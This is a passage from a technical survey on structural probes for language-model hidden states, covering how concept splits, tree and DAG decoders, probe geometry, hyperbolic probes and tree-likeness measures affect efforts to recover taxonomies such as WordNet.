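
### Splitting by concept

Splitting the data by pairs, with some in the training set and others in the test set, puts the same concepts in both. Suppose a probe has learned from training pairs that dog is 1 edge from animal and poodle is 2. In a tree, the distance between dog and poodle must then be 1 or 3, so the probe has only two values to choose between when it is tested on that pair.

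Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers trained on older word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. If the training set contains (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) as true pairs, such a classifier can learn to accept anything paired with "animal". On one of their five datasets, a classifier given only the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning, reached an F1 of 0.96. Adding word vectors for both words did not improve the score.

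The remedy is to split the concepts so that no word occurs in both sets. This means discarding every pair with one word in each set, which was about half of the data for Levy and colleagues. *RankAlign* (2025), a study of language models that includes hypernym pairs, discards less data. It treats the pairs as edges of a graph and uses the Kernighan–Lin algorithm to divide the words into two groups with few pairs between them. This left 3,095 pairs, compared with 4,000 in the study's random split.

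Scores usually fall under such a split. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), the best classifier on word vectors dropped from an F1 of 0.746 to 0.637, and a system that also used sentences containing both words dropped from 0.901 to 0.700. The split by words left less than half as much training data, which may explain some of the drop. The validation set also needs its own words, because if it shares words with the training set, choosing settings by validation score rewards memorisation. The same paper objects that in practice one has usually seen at least one of the two words before, so knowing that "animal" is a typical hypernym is useful. That objection is fair for building a dictionary, but it doesn't apply to probing, because the aim of a probing study is to find out what the hidden states contain.

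Even a split by concept doesn't force a probe to learn the relation. With no shared words, Levy and colleagues found that classifiers using only the second word's vector came within 5 points of the best classifier on four of the five datasets. The classifiers also accepted mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal) almost as often as true ones. They had learned to recognise words for categories, including new ones. Levy and colleagues traced this to the fact that a linear classifier on two concatenated vectors never multiplies one by the other, so it can't check whether the two fit together. A distance probe can, as expanding its formula shows:

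$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 + \lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 - 2\,(Bh_i)^{\top}(Bh_j)$$

The last term compares the two concepts. The first two terms each depend on only one concept, so a distance probe can still get part of its score from recognising general and specific words. Testing it on mismatched pairs would show how much of the score comes from this.

For described graphs, testing with new names is the equivalent of splitting by concept. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that new names lowered their probe's scores much more than new wordings of the relations did, though the scores stayed well above chance.

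### Decoding a directed tree

Using a depth probe to direct the edges of a minimum spanning tree doesn't always give a taxonomy. In the earlier example, the spanning tree joined animal to dog, dog to poodle, and animal to cat. If the depth probe had predicted a depth of 0.8 for poodle and 0.9 for dog, the edge would point from poodle to dog, and dog would have two parents, animal and poodle.

The directed counterpart is the minimum spanning arborescence. It is the graph with the lowest total edge weight in which one node is the root, every other node has exactly one parent, and there are no loops. Kulmizev and colleagues set the weight of an edge to the predicted distance if the parent is shallower than the child, and to infinity otherwise. Depth then increases along every permitted edge, so loops can't form, and each node's parent is the nearest shallower node. In the example, poodle would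 attach to animal, the only node shallower than itself. The result is a proper tree with two correct edges and one wrong edge, the one from animal to poodle.

Aspillaga and colleagues had no depth probe. Their classifier estimated, for each ordered pair, the probability that the first concept is a direct or indirect parent of the second, and they used 1 minus this probability as the cost. Loops are now possible. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

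| Parent | Child | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | poodle | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| poodle | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| animal | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| animal | poodle | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Choosing the highest-scoring parent for each concept separately would make dog and poodle each other's parent and disconnect them from animal. With animal as the root, the minimum-weight arborescence is animal → dog → poodle, with a total weight of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for animal → poodle → dog. To find the root, Aspillaga and colleagues compared the best arborescence for each possible root and kept the one with the highest total score.

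This cost works only if the classifier is more confident about direct parents than about remote ancestors, which was the case in their data. They also tried a cost that favours pairs sharing many ancestors and descendants. Dog and poodle share the ancestor animal, while animal and poodle share none, so dog becomes poodle's parent even if the classifier is equally confident in both pairs.

An arborescence gives each concept except the root exactly one parent, whatever the scores are. In WordNet, a concept can have more than one parent. For example, "dog" is listed under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so the decoder will miss at least one of these edges.

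Even random vectors yield a spanning tree or an arborescence, and some of its edges can be correct by chance. A tree on $N$ nodes contains $N-1$ of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, and with random vectors each pair is equally likely to be included, so the expected UUAS is $2/N$. That is 50% for four concepts and about 4% for 46. If direction must also be correct, the expected score is half as high. Scores on small graphs should therefore be reported with their chance level.

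### Decoding a graph with several parents

In a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, edges have directions and never form a loop, but a node may have several parents. Suppose dog sits under both canine and pet, which both sit under animal. This graph has four edges, and a tree on four nodes can hold only three. One alternative is to set thresholds on two predictions for each pair, the distance and the probability that the two nodes are adjacent:

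| Pair | Predicted distance | Adjacency probability | True edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, canine | 1.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| animal, pet | 1.0 | 0.8 | yes |
| canine, dog | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| pet, dog | 1.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| canine, pet | 1.4 | 0.4 | no |
| animal, dog | 1.9 | 0.5 | no |

Keeping pairs with a distance of at most 1.5 and a probability of at least 0.5 recovers exactly the four true edges. The distance threshold removes the pair of animal and dog, and the probability threshold removes canine and pet. Each edge then runs from the node with the smaller predicted depth to the one with the larger, so there can be no loops. The result depends on the thresholds, and raising the probability threshold to 0.7 would lose the edge between pet and dog.

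Zhong and colleagues used this method with an added first step. In their graphs the deepest node is the final answer, and they first gave every other node its most probable edge to a deeper node. They then added the remaining pairs that passed both thresholds, which they had tuned on development data. The first step guarantees that every node leads to the final answer, so here too the decoder imposes some structure regardless of the hidden states. The decoder also uses the distance probe's predictions for all pairs, although they trained the probe only on pairs in which one node leads to the other, because other pairs have no defined distance in their scheme.

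How hard it is to find the edges depends on the shape of the graphs. In the test set, 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs one level apart (90%) were adjacent, compared with about 11% of pairs two levels apart and 8% of pairs five levels apart. Using only the true depths and joining every pair one level apart would give 90% precision and 82% recall, for an F1 of 0.86 over all pairs. A high edge score on such graphs can therefore come mostly from getting the order of the steps right.

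### Why most proposed edges can be wrong

True edges are rare in a large graph. A tree of 1,000 concepts has 999 edges among 999,000 ordered pairs. A probe that finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly accepts 1% of the other pairs would return about 899 true edges and 9,980 false ones, for a precision of about 8%. On a test set with equally many true and false pairs, the same probe would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94.

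In any tree of $N$ concepts, one ordered pair in $N$ is a true edge. If the probe has recall $r$ and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the false pairs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + f(N-1)}$$

| Concepts | Ordered pairs | Precision at $r = 0.9$, $f = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2,070 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 8% |
| 82,000 | 6.7 billion | 0.1% |

The last row is about the size of WordNet's noun graph, treated as a tree. Aspillaga and colleagues scored their classifier on balanced pairs, and they warn that a real reconstruction would involve far more unrelated pairs. They also gave related and unrelated pairs equal total weight in training, so a score of 0.5 means an even chance that a pair is related only when half of all pairs are. If only one pair in 1,000 were related, a pair would need a score of about 0.999 to have an even chance.

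A tree decoder limits the number of false edges, because it returns 999 edges however many pairs pass the threshold. But at a false positive rate of 1%, each concept still has about ten false parents above the threshold, and the true parent has to score higher than all of them.

Real data show the same effect. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015), a classifier on the differences between word vectors recognised part–whole pairs with an F1 of 0.97 when every test pair belonged to one of nine known relations. A second test used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation and added as many random word pairs as there were related ones. Recall for part–whole pairs was 0.96, but precision was only 0.13 because the classifier wrongly accepted pairs such as (series, radio). The effect depends on the relation, since precision for hypernyms stayed at 0.95.

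Adding harder negatives to the training data fixed most of this. The study used true pairs in reverse order, which teach the classifier the direction of the relation, and pairs that combine words from two different true pairs, which keep it from accepting just any two words of the right kind. Precision for part–whole pairs rose to 0.95, but recall fell to 0.84. For hypernyms, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.84 and F1 dropped slightly. The test was still easy, because half of its pairs were related, compared with one in 1,000 in the example above.

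## Which graphs a distance probe can represent

A distance probe can fit a graph exactly only if there are points whose squared distances equal the graph's path lengths. Such points always exist for a tree, because each edge can have a direction perpendicular to all the others. Many knowledge graphs are not trees, and some have no such points in any number of dimensions. A probe will make errors on those graphs even if the model has learned them perfectly.

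### Two parents with three children

Take two parents and three children, with an edge from each parent to each child and no other edges. Each child is one edge from each parent. The children are two edges from each other, and so are the parents.

The three children must be at squared distance 2 from each other, so they form an equilateral triangle with sides of length $\sqrt{2}$. The centre of this triangle is at squared distance 2/3 from each corner. A parent has to be equally far from all three children, so it lies on a line through the centre at right angles to the triangle. By Pythagoras, its squared height $h^2$ above the centre is

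$$h^2 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The parents are furthest apart when they are on opposite sides of the triangle. Their squared distance is then $(2h)^2 = 4/3$, but the graph requires 2. Extra dimensions don't help, because each parent is still at distance $h$ from the centre, so the two can be at most $2h$ apart.

With only two shared children, the four nodes fit exactly as the corners of a square. With $k$ shared children and every other distance exact, the parents' squared distance can be at most $4/k$, which falls further below the correct value of 2 as $k$ grows. Hewitt and Manning's loss adds up absolute errors, and it is smallest when all the error is in the distance between the parents. At $k = 4$ the parents are as close as if they shared an edge. At $k = 5$ they are closer to each other than to any of their children, so a minimum spanning tree would join them first, by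 a false edge.

### Where this shape occurs

Any family with three children contains this shape if the graph records only parent-child links. Adding an edge for marriage lowers the required distance between the parents to 1, which allows an exact fit for up to four children. The same shape appears when two actors star in the same three films or two countries belong to the same three organisations.

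In a taxonomy, two shared children can be enough to rule out an exact fit. Path length ignores direction, so if "canine" and "pet" share two children and both sit under "animal", they have three shared neighbours. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,213 nodes with more than one parent in WordNet's noun graph, so about 21,500 of the graph's 82,115 nouns have more than one route to the top. A second parent alone doesn't rule out an exact fit, because it creates only a single loop, which a probe can fit exactly.

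Obata (2022), in *Primary Non-QE Graphs on Six Vertices*, worked out which small graphs a distance probe can represent. All connected graphs with up to four nodes fit, as do all but two with five nodes. One of those two is the graph in which two parents share three children. Of the 112 connected graphs with six nodes, 27 do not fit. Loops, grids and graphs in which every pair of nodes shares an edge fit at any size. A larger graph does not fit if it contains the two parents and three children with no further edges among them, because other nodes can't bring the parents closer than two edges.

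Transport networks have a similar problem. If three metro lines join two interchange stations, each with stops in between, a distance probe usually can't represent the resulting graph. In *Quadratic Embedding of Theta Graphs via Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Skrzypczyk (2026) determined which graphs made of two nodes joined by three separate paths can be represented. Any such graph can be if one path is a single edge. Otherwise, two of the paths must have lengths 2 and 3, and the third must have length 3, 5 or 7.

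A researcher can check a reference graph before running any model. By a theorem of Schoenberg's that both papers use, a graph with path lengths $d(i,j)$ fits exactly if and only if

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d(i,j) \le 0$$

for every choice of node weights $f_i$ that add up to zero. Giving each parent a weight of 3 and each child a weight of −2 makes the sum 12, so that graph fails. If a reference graph fails, the fair comparison for a probe's score is the best that freely placed points could achieve, since part of the error comes from the geometry and would occur with any model.

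### Separating rotation from scaling

Limisiewicz and Mareček changed how the probe learns its matrix, which they factored as $B = UDV^{\top}$. Because $U$ has no effect on distances, they trained only the rotation $V$ and one scaling factor per axis. A penalty on $V^{\top}V - I$ keeps $V$ a rotation or reflection. Several probes can share $V$ while each has its own scaling factors, which shows whether they use the same axes.

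This probe can represent exactly the same graphs as the original, so it does not help with the two parents. It is easier to interpret, however, and memorises slightly less. On randomly generated trees, the correlation between predicted and true distances in the training data fell from 0.242 to 0.220. The test correlation hardly changed for real grammar trees (0.843 and 0.842) and fell from 0.816 to 0.803 for WordNet's hypernym tree. The rotation is essential, because with scaling factors alone the correlation for grammar trees was only 0.513, so the network does not store syntax along its original axes.

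### Non-linear probes

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, questioned the assumption that a linear map should be able to extract the trees. They kept the matrix $B$, and therefore the number of trained parameters, but computed distances with a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that equals the inner product of two vectors after some non-linear transformation:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = \kappa(h_i,h_i) - 2\kappa(h_i,h_j) + \kappa(h_j,h_j)$$

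Of the three non-linear kernels they tried, only the radial basis function (RBF) kernel helped in every language. It gives

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, it raised UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. The correlation with true distances fell in three of the six. White and colleagues explain that this squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe can't match long paths and training concentrates on nearby words. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and pointed out that the RBF formula resembles the one for attention.

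The formula casts doubt on that conclusion. The RBF distance increases with $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$, so it ranks word pairs in the same order as a linear probe with the same $B$. UUAS and Spearman correlation depend only on this order. A linear probe using the RBF probe's $B$ would therefore get the same scores, which means that the RBF kernel helped training reach a better linear map.

Kernels don't make more graphs representable either. A kernel distance is an ordinary distance between transformed vectors, possibly in infinitely many dimensions, and the argument about the two parents holds in any number of dimensions.

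Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probe because they found its description of the distance unclear. They built a variant that transforms each mapped vector separately. Their RBF version reached a UUAS of 69.7% on the last layer of BERT-base, compared with 66.7% for a linear probe, but the gap on BERT-large was only 0.7 points.

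### Hyperbolic probes

Hyperbolic space has more room far from the centre than flat space does. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63. In the standard hyperbolic plane its circumference is about 69,000, because circumference grows exponentially with radius. The number of nodes in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth. A tree in which every node has two children has 1,024 nodes at depth 10. Spread evenly around the circle, they would be about 0.06 apart on the flat plane and about 67 apart on the hyperbolic one.

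Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, used the Poincaré ball, which represents all of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Distances stretch towards the edge, so that the edge itself is infinitely far from the centre. Their probe maps a hidden state linearly to 64 dimensions, moves the result into the ball with a fixed formula, and applies a second matrix there to keep training stable. They trained it so that squared hyperbolic distance matches path length, and compared it with Hewitt and Manning's published scores on the same data:

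| | UUAS, flat (%) | UUAS, hyperbolic (%) | Correlation, flat | Correlation, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The hyperbolic probe did better than the flat probe only where the vectors contain information about context, which suggests it isn't simply a better parser. Its lead was largest for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions. When Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, its scores approached those of the flat probe.

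Squared flat distance can represent every tree, so hyperbolic space is not needed for that. It may still give a good approximation in fewer dimensions, because an exact flat fit needs one dimension per edge. Coenen and colleagues suggested the flat construction as a simpler alternative to hyperbolic embeddings. The argument about exponential room also applies only loosely here, because Chen and colleagues squared the distance. A word at depth 10 therefore belongs at radius $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, where a hyperbolic circle has a circumference of only about 74. Chen and colleagues say that their results do not show that BERT's syntactic space is hyperbolic.

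Hyperbolic space fits graphs with loops less well than flat space does. For two parents and three children, the same calculation gives a maximum squared distance between the parents of about 1.21 in standard hyperbolic space, compared with 1.33 in flat space. With two children, flat space fits the graph exactly, with a squared distance of 2 between the parents, but hyperbolic space allows at most 1.73. This agrees with a remark in *Poincaré GloVe* (2018) that graphs far from tree-like tend to have long cycles or to resist embedding in low-dimensional hyperbolic space.

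Using hyperbolic formulas also doesn't guarantee that the curvature matters. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) audited seven hyperbolic models of images and text and found their vectors so close to the centre that the curvature stretched distances by at most 2.2%. Chen and colleagues' test with different curvatures is useful because it shows that their probe's scores do depend on the curvature.

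### How tree-like hidden states are

One can also measure how tree-like a set of points is without a probe or a reference graph. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. The sums are 4, 4 and 2 for the tree of animal, dog, cat and poodle, and 4, 2 and 2 for the loop of animal, canine, pet and dog. Gromov's $\delta$ is half the difference between the two largest sums, so it is 0 for the tree and 1 for the loop.

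Because $\delta$ grows with the distances, researchers divide it by the largest distance in the set. *LAtte* (2026) also doubles the result, following *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019), so that it ranges from 0 (perfectly tree-like) to 1 (not tree-like at all).

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured $\delta$ divided by the largest distance, without doubling, for ten open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens per prompt and layer. Their median values for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B were:

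| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Code | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

By this measure the middle layers are the least tree-like, and the value dropped in the last layer for every model and prompt set. Differences between models of similar size were larger than the effect of size. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lowest median for the last layer (0.429) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the highest (0.633). Training on code lowered the value for code prompts from 0.676 to 0.438.

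These values can't come from the formula as the paper states it. With straight-line distances, which Yang and colleagues say they used, $\delta$ divided by the largest distance is at most about 0.29, the value for the corners of a square. Even doubling this ratio would only raise the limit to 0.59. The calculation must have differed from the stated one, so the comparison between layers is tentative and the absolute values are hard to interpret.

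A low value would not prove a hierarchy either. If all points are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and $\delta$ is 0. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly equally far apart, so they score close to 0 too. Conversely, a tree that fits squared distance exactly can score above 0, because $\delta$ uses unsquared distances. For example, four nodes at positions 0, 4, 5 and 9 along a chain score about 0.08.

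The embedding layer's high values on three of the four prompt sets also contrast with an earlier finding, reported in the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), that the token embeddings of a pretrained GPT model are strongly tree-like. Frequent tokens were near the origin and rare ones further out. That pattern could reflect word frequency as much as a hierarchy of meanings.

### Trees inside layers that are not tree-like

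Probes tend to work best in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues found the most syntax in the middle of BERT-base, and the best layers for described graphs in Llama 3 8B were also near the middle. This is possible even if the middle layers are the least tree-like, because $\delta$ describes the whole hidden state, while a probe can ignore most of it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that middle layers have to represent word identity, grammar, wider context and the task at the same time, and that the last layer condenses this into what is needed to predict the next token. Combining simple structures can produce something that isn't a tree. For example, one direction might separate nouns from verbs, and a perpendicular one might separate words about food from words about sport. Each direction alone gives a tree with two nodes and one edge, but the four combinations form a square, the least tree-like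 arrangement of four points in flat space. A probe that keeps only one direction recovers that direction's tree perfectly.

Limisiewicz and Mareček found this kind of separation in BERT-large. When they trained probes jointly on layer 16, the distance probe for grammar used 126 of the 1,024 axes and the one for hypernyms used 131, with none in common. Neither probe used the remaining three-quarters of the axes, though these still contribute to distances between whole hidden states. The two sets were also separate in layer 6, but in the last layer the separation almost disappeared.

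This makes the explanation plausible, but the evidence comes from different models. Limisiewicz and Mareček studied BERT, while Yang and colleagues measured newer models that process text from left to right. A more direct test would compare $\delta$ before and after applying a trained $B$ to the same layer, using sentences not used to train the probe.

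## Concept taxonomies learned in training

In 2021, Aspillaga and colleagues tested whether nine models had learned WordNet's hypernym relations from ordinary text, then used a small classifier to rebuild part of the taxonomy. The classifier distinguished related concepts from unrelated ones fairly well, but the rebuilt trees differed greatly from WordNet's.

### Scoring pairs of concepts

Two of the nine models, Word2Vec and GloVe, give each word the same vector in every sentence. ELMo, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT compute a word's hidden states from the whole sentence. GPT-2 and T5 are text generators.

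Each training example was a triplet containing a concept such as "poodle", one of its direct or indirect hypernyms, such as "animal", and a concept from an unrelated part of WordNet, such as "sonata". Only one of the six ordered pairs in a triplet is a true relation. One false pair is the true pair in reverse, and the other four include the unrelated concept. Aspillaga and colleagues tried to use each concept equally often as the general and the specific member of a pair, so that recognising typical hypernyms would help little.

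A linear layer mapped both node vectors to a smaller space. A network with one hidden layer then took the two concatenated results and predicted whether the relation held. With random vectors in place of the models' vectors, this classifier was right about 50% of the time. It could hardly have done better, because the test concepts did not occur in training and a random vector contains no information about an unseen concept.

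The table gives the results for the largest version of each model, along with the tree edit distances discussed below.

| Model | F1 on pairs | Edits, confidence cost | Edits, shared-relations cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.77 | 59 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.79 | 60 | 56 |
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 57 | 53 |
| T5 | 0.81 | 55 | 58 |
| ELMo | 0.83 | 55 | 52 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 48 | 49 |
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 54 | 56 |
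| XLNet | 0.82 | 48 | 52 |
| ALBERT | 0.82 | 50 | 53 |

The smaller version of RoBERTa had the highest F1, 0.84. GloVe reached 0.79 without any sentence context, so context added at most about 0.05. BERT and RoBERTa did best in their upper layers, and XLNet and ALBERT in their early ones. In T5, most of the information was in the encoder, the half that processes the input.

The test was also easier than it may look because four of every five false pairs contained a concept from a distant part of WordNet. The classifier rarely had to do more than separate related concepts from unrelated ones, such as "poodle" and "sonata". To place "poodle" in a tree, it would have to rank "dog" above "cat" and "wolf" as the parent, and the triplets included no such comparisons.

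### What 48 edits mean for a tree of 46 concepts

For the reconstruction, Aspillaga and colleagues chose 46 concepts that the classifier had not seen, with relations that a reader would easily recognise. They decoded the classifier's scores into a minimum-weight arborescence, once with each of the two costs introduced earlier: the confidence cost, which is 1 minus the predicted probability, and the shared-relations cost

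$$d(u,v) = -\,h_{uv}\sum_{j}\big(h_{uj}h_{vj} + h_{ju}h_{jv}\big)$$

where $h_{uv}$ is the predicted probability that $u$ is a direct or indirect parent of $v$, and $j$ runs over all other concepts. The first product counts descendants that $u$ and $v$ share, and the second counts shared ancestors. With a perfect classifier and the four concepts used earlier, this cost puts poodle under dog but can't place cat. The true edge from animal and the false one from dog both cost 0, because a concept with no descendants directly below the root shares no relations with its parent. In practice neither cost was clearly better. The confidence cost gave the better tree for five models and the shared-relations cost for three.

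Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into another, where a change deletes, inserts or renames one node. Suppose the cheapest sequence of changes keeps $m$ of the 46 nodes and renames $r$ of those. It must then delete $46-m$ nodes and insert as many, so if every change costs 1, as is usual, the distance is

$$2(46-m) + r$$

At a distance of 48, the number of nodes neither moved nor renamed is $m-r = 22 - r/2$. Even the best reconstructions therefore left at most 22 of the 46 concepts in place, and the worst, at 60 edits, left at most 16.

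If the decoder attaches "dog" and the five breeds below it to the wrong parent, only one edge is wrong, but the repair can take 12 edits. A high edit count therefore does not mean that more than half of the edges were wrong, and Aspillaga and colleagues do not report how many were correct.

They also give no baseline, and a very simple one might have beaten all nine models. This baseline is a tree that puts the other 45 concepts directly under the correct root. Correcting it takes two edits for each intermediate concept, one to delete it and one to insert it above its children. If every concept with children has at least two, a tree of 46 concepts has at most 21 intermediate ones, so the baseline needs at most 42 edits, ignoring the order of siblings. An excerpt with many single-child concepts would need more. The edit distances are therefore useful for comparing the models, but they do not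 show that any of the trees is good.

### Which relations came out wrong

In the graph from BERT-large, Aspillaga and colleagues found that the main categories were right but the finer relations were often wrong. For most models, F1 scores likewise fell as concepts became more specific, and they were higher for concepts with many subclasses. They suggest this is because texts about dogs, cats and chihuahuas are all also about animals, so the training data covers "animal" in many more contexts than "chihuahua". Another possible reason is the choice of triplets, which did not train the classifier to tell closely related concepts apart. A probe trained to make those distinctions might have recovered more detail from the same hidden states.

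The probe detected close relations more reliably than distant ones, so it was better at identifying a chihuahua as a dog than as an entity. It did worse on very frequent words, especially with the fixed word vectors and the text generators. A word's number of senses made almost no difference for the models that use context.

The hardest category for nearly every model was "taxonomic group", which contains biological groups such as families and genera. BERT scored 0.48 there, compared with 0.85 for social groups and 0.79 for animals. GPT-2 scored only 0.30. After reading the sentences, Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the context was misleading, because replacing the group's name with another often left a valid sentence.

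Tokenization may also have contributed. Genus names are rare Latin words that many models split into pieces, and the study kept only the first piece. Word2Vec, GloVe and ELMo, which have one vector per whole word, scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on genera, while BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ALBERT and GPT-2 scored between 0.26 and 0.46. T5 doesn't fit this explanation, since it also splits words but scored 0.72.

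### Why one linear probe failed and another worked

Aspillaga and colleagues' linear probes failed, and they concluded that the models encode meaning in nonlinear subspaces. They give no scores for those probes. Limisiewicz and Mareček got good results with linear maps on BERT-large, which both studies tested. Their ordinary depth probe reached a Spearman correlation of 0.892 with WordNet depth, and the orthogonal version, which separates rotation from scaling, reached 0.882. On random trees, the two probes reached only 0.206 and 0.136, even on the training data. The orthogonal depth probe needed 19 of the 1,024 axes, and the orthogonal probe for hypernym distance needed 263.

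The two studies set different tasks. Limisiewicz and Mareček asked whether the probe ranks the nouns and verbs within one sentence correctly. Aspillaga and colleagues needed to know whether one concept is an ancestor of another, and distance alone can't settle that. Animal and poodle are two edges apart, and so are dog and cat, but only the first pair is related. In a tree, $u$ is an ancestor of $v$ exactly when

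$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{depth}(v) - \mathrm{depth}(u)$$

For any other pair, the left side is larger by at least 2. A distance probe and a depth probe together could therefore identify ancestors, but only if their combined error stayed below about one edge. Ranking a sentence's words fairly well requires much less precision.

The choice of words also helped the linear probes. Limisiewicz and Mareček split their data by sentence, so common words occur in both training and test sentences. They also looked up each word by its base form, so "dog" always has the same depth. A probe could therefore learn the depths of common words individually. The random trees don't test for this, because they belong to sentences and don't give each word a fixed depth. A probe that only told nouns from verbs would also get many depths in the right order, because WordNet's verb trees are much shallower than its noun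 tree. This may be one reason why 19 axes were enough.

Geometry is also an obstacle for larger graphs. The words of one sentence involve only a few branches of WordNet, but the full noun graph contains thousands of concepts with several parents, which a squared distance may be unable to fit. Orhan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 for the full graph in a larger model, about half of what the linear probes reached within sentences. The failure that Aspillaga and colleagues report could therefore occur even if hidden states encode much of the taxonomy linearly.

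### The limits of a ready-made reference graph

All these probes were trained on a human-made graph. They can show that hidden states agree with WordNet, but not that a model has a category that WordNet lacks. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) gives the example of birds that swim and hunt, which English has no common word for. If a model represented these birds as a group, a hypernym probe would miss the group or count it as an error.

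Several newer methods need fewer labelled relations or none. People still make choices that affect the result, such as which concepts to include, which attributes matter and what shape the graph may take.

### A taxonomy planted in the training text

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught models an invented taxonomy of eight entities with made-up names, arranged as the leaves of a binary tree with three levels of branching. Every entity inherited two properties from each branching point above it. Siblings therefore shared six properties, entities one level further apart shared four, and the most distant shared two. The training sentences, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", gave an entity and one of its properties but never mentioned a category.

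They continued training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, for 5,000 steps, with these sentences making up about 2–4% of the tokens. Afterwards they took each entity's layer-8 hidden state at the last token of its name and clustered the eight vectors. In each round, the algorithm, Matching Affinity Clustering, pairs up all the clusters so that the total cosine distance within pairs is as small as possible, then merges each pair, so eight clusters become four, then two, then one.

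The tree recovered from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 matched the planted tree exactly. A balanced binary tree with eight named leaves has 315 possible arrangements, so a random one would match with a probability of about 0.3%. The tree from the 160-million-parameter Pythia was nearly right. Neither model gave the correct tree before the extra training. Because the names were invented, the grouping must have come from the added text, which no study of WordNet can establish so clearly. The models did not need the hierarchy stated explicitly, although shared properties are themselves a pattern of word co-occurrence.

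The method depends on knowing the tree's shape beforehand, because its algorithm returns a balanced binary tree for any eight vectors. Sobotka and colleagues chose this algorithm because standard clustering usually produces unbalanced trees. The published trees also come from a single run. The paper's other measurement has neither weakness. Over three runs, each with new names, the average cosine similarity between two entities rose with the depth of their closest shared category.

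The experiment also suggests that larger models do not necessarily have clearer taxonomies. After training on new properties, the models gave an entity a higher probability of having a property learned for its sibling than one learned for a more distant entity. With the same amount of added text, this preference was weaker in larger models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and so need the categories less. They show recovered trees only for the two smaller models, so it is unclear whether the tree in the hidden states also weakens with model size. The preference also disappeared within a few hundred steps after the added sentences stopped.

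### Hierarchies in nested retrieval embeddings

Search systems often use a model that turns a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. Some of these models are trained with a method named after Matryoshka dolls, which makes the first 64 or 128 numbers of the vector usable alone as a shorter embedding. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) asked whether short embeddings encode broad categories and longer ones encode finer distinctions.

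They took category names from Wikipedia and the preprint archive arXiv, and checked whether the ten nearest neighbours of each embedding belonged to the same category. Across three models, prefixes did better than equally many numbers in shuffled order in 141 of 160 comparisons, with the largest advantage for short prefixes. A measure based on the raw prefixes, without any training, also identified the more general concept in 69.1% of parent–child pairs and in 91.3% of pairs at least two levels apart. It was at chance for siblings, where neither concept is more general. Word frequency could explain some of this accuracy, since general concepts tend to have more common names.

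To get from this ordering to a graph, Kim and Joe did need labelled relations. They trained a probe on 80% of the Wikipedia graph's edges, using an order embedding, in which none of a parent's coordinates may exceed its child's. The cost of making $i$ the parent of $j$ is

$$v(i,j) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; f_k(i) - f_k(j)\big)^2$$

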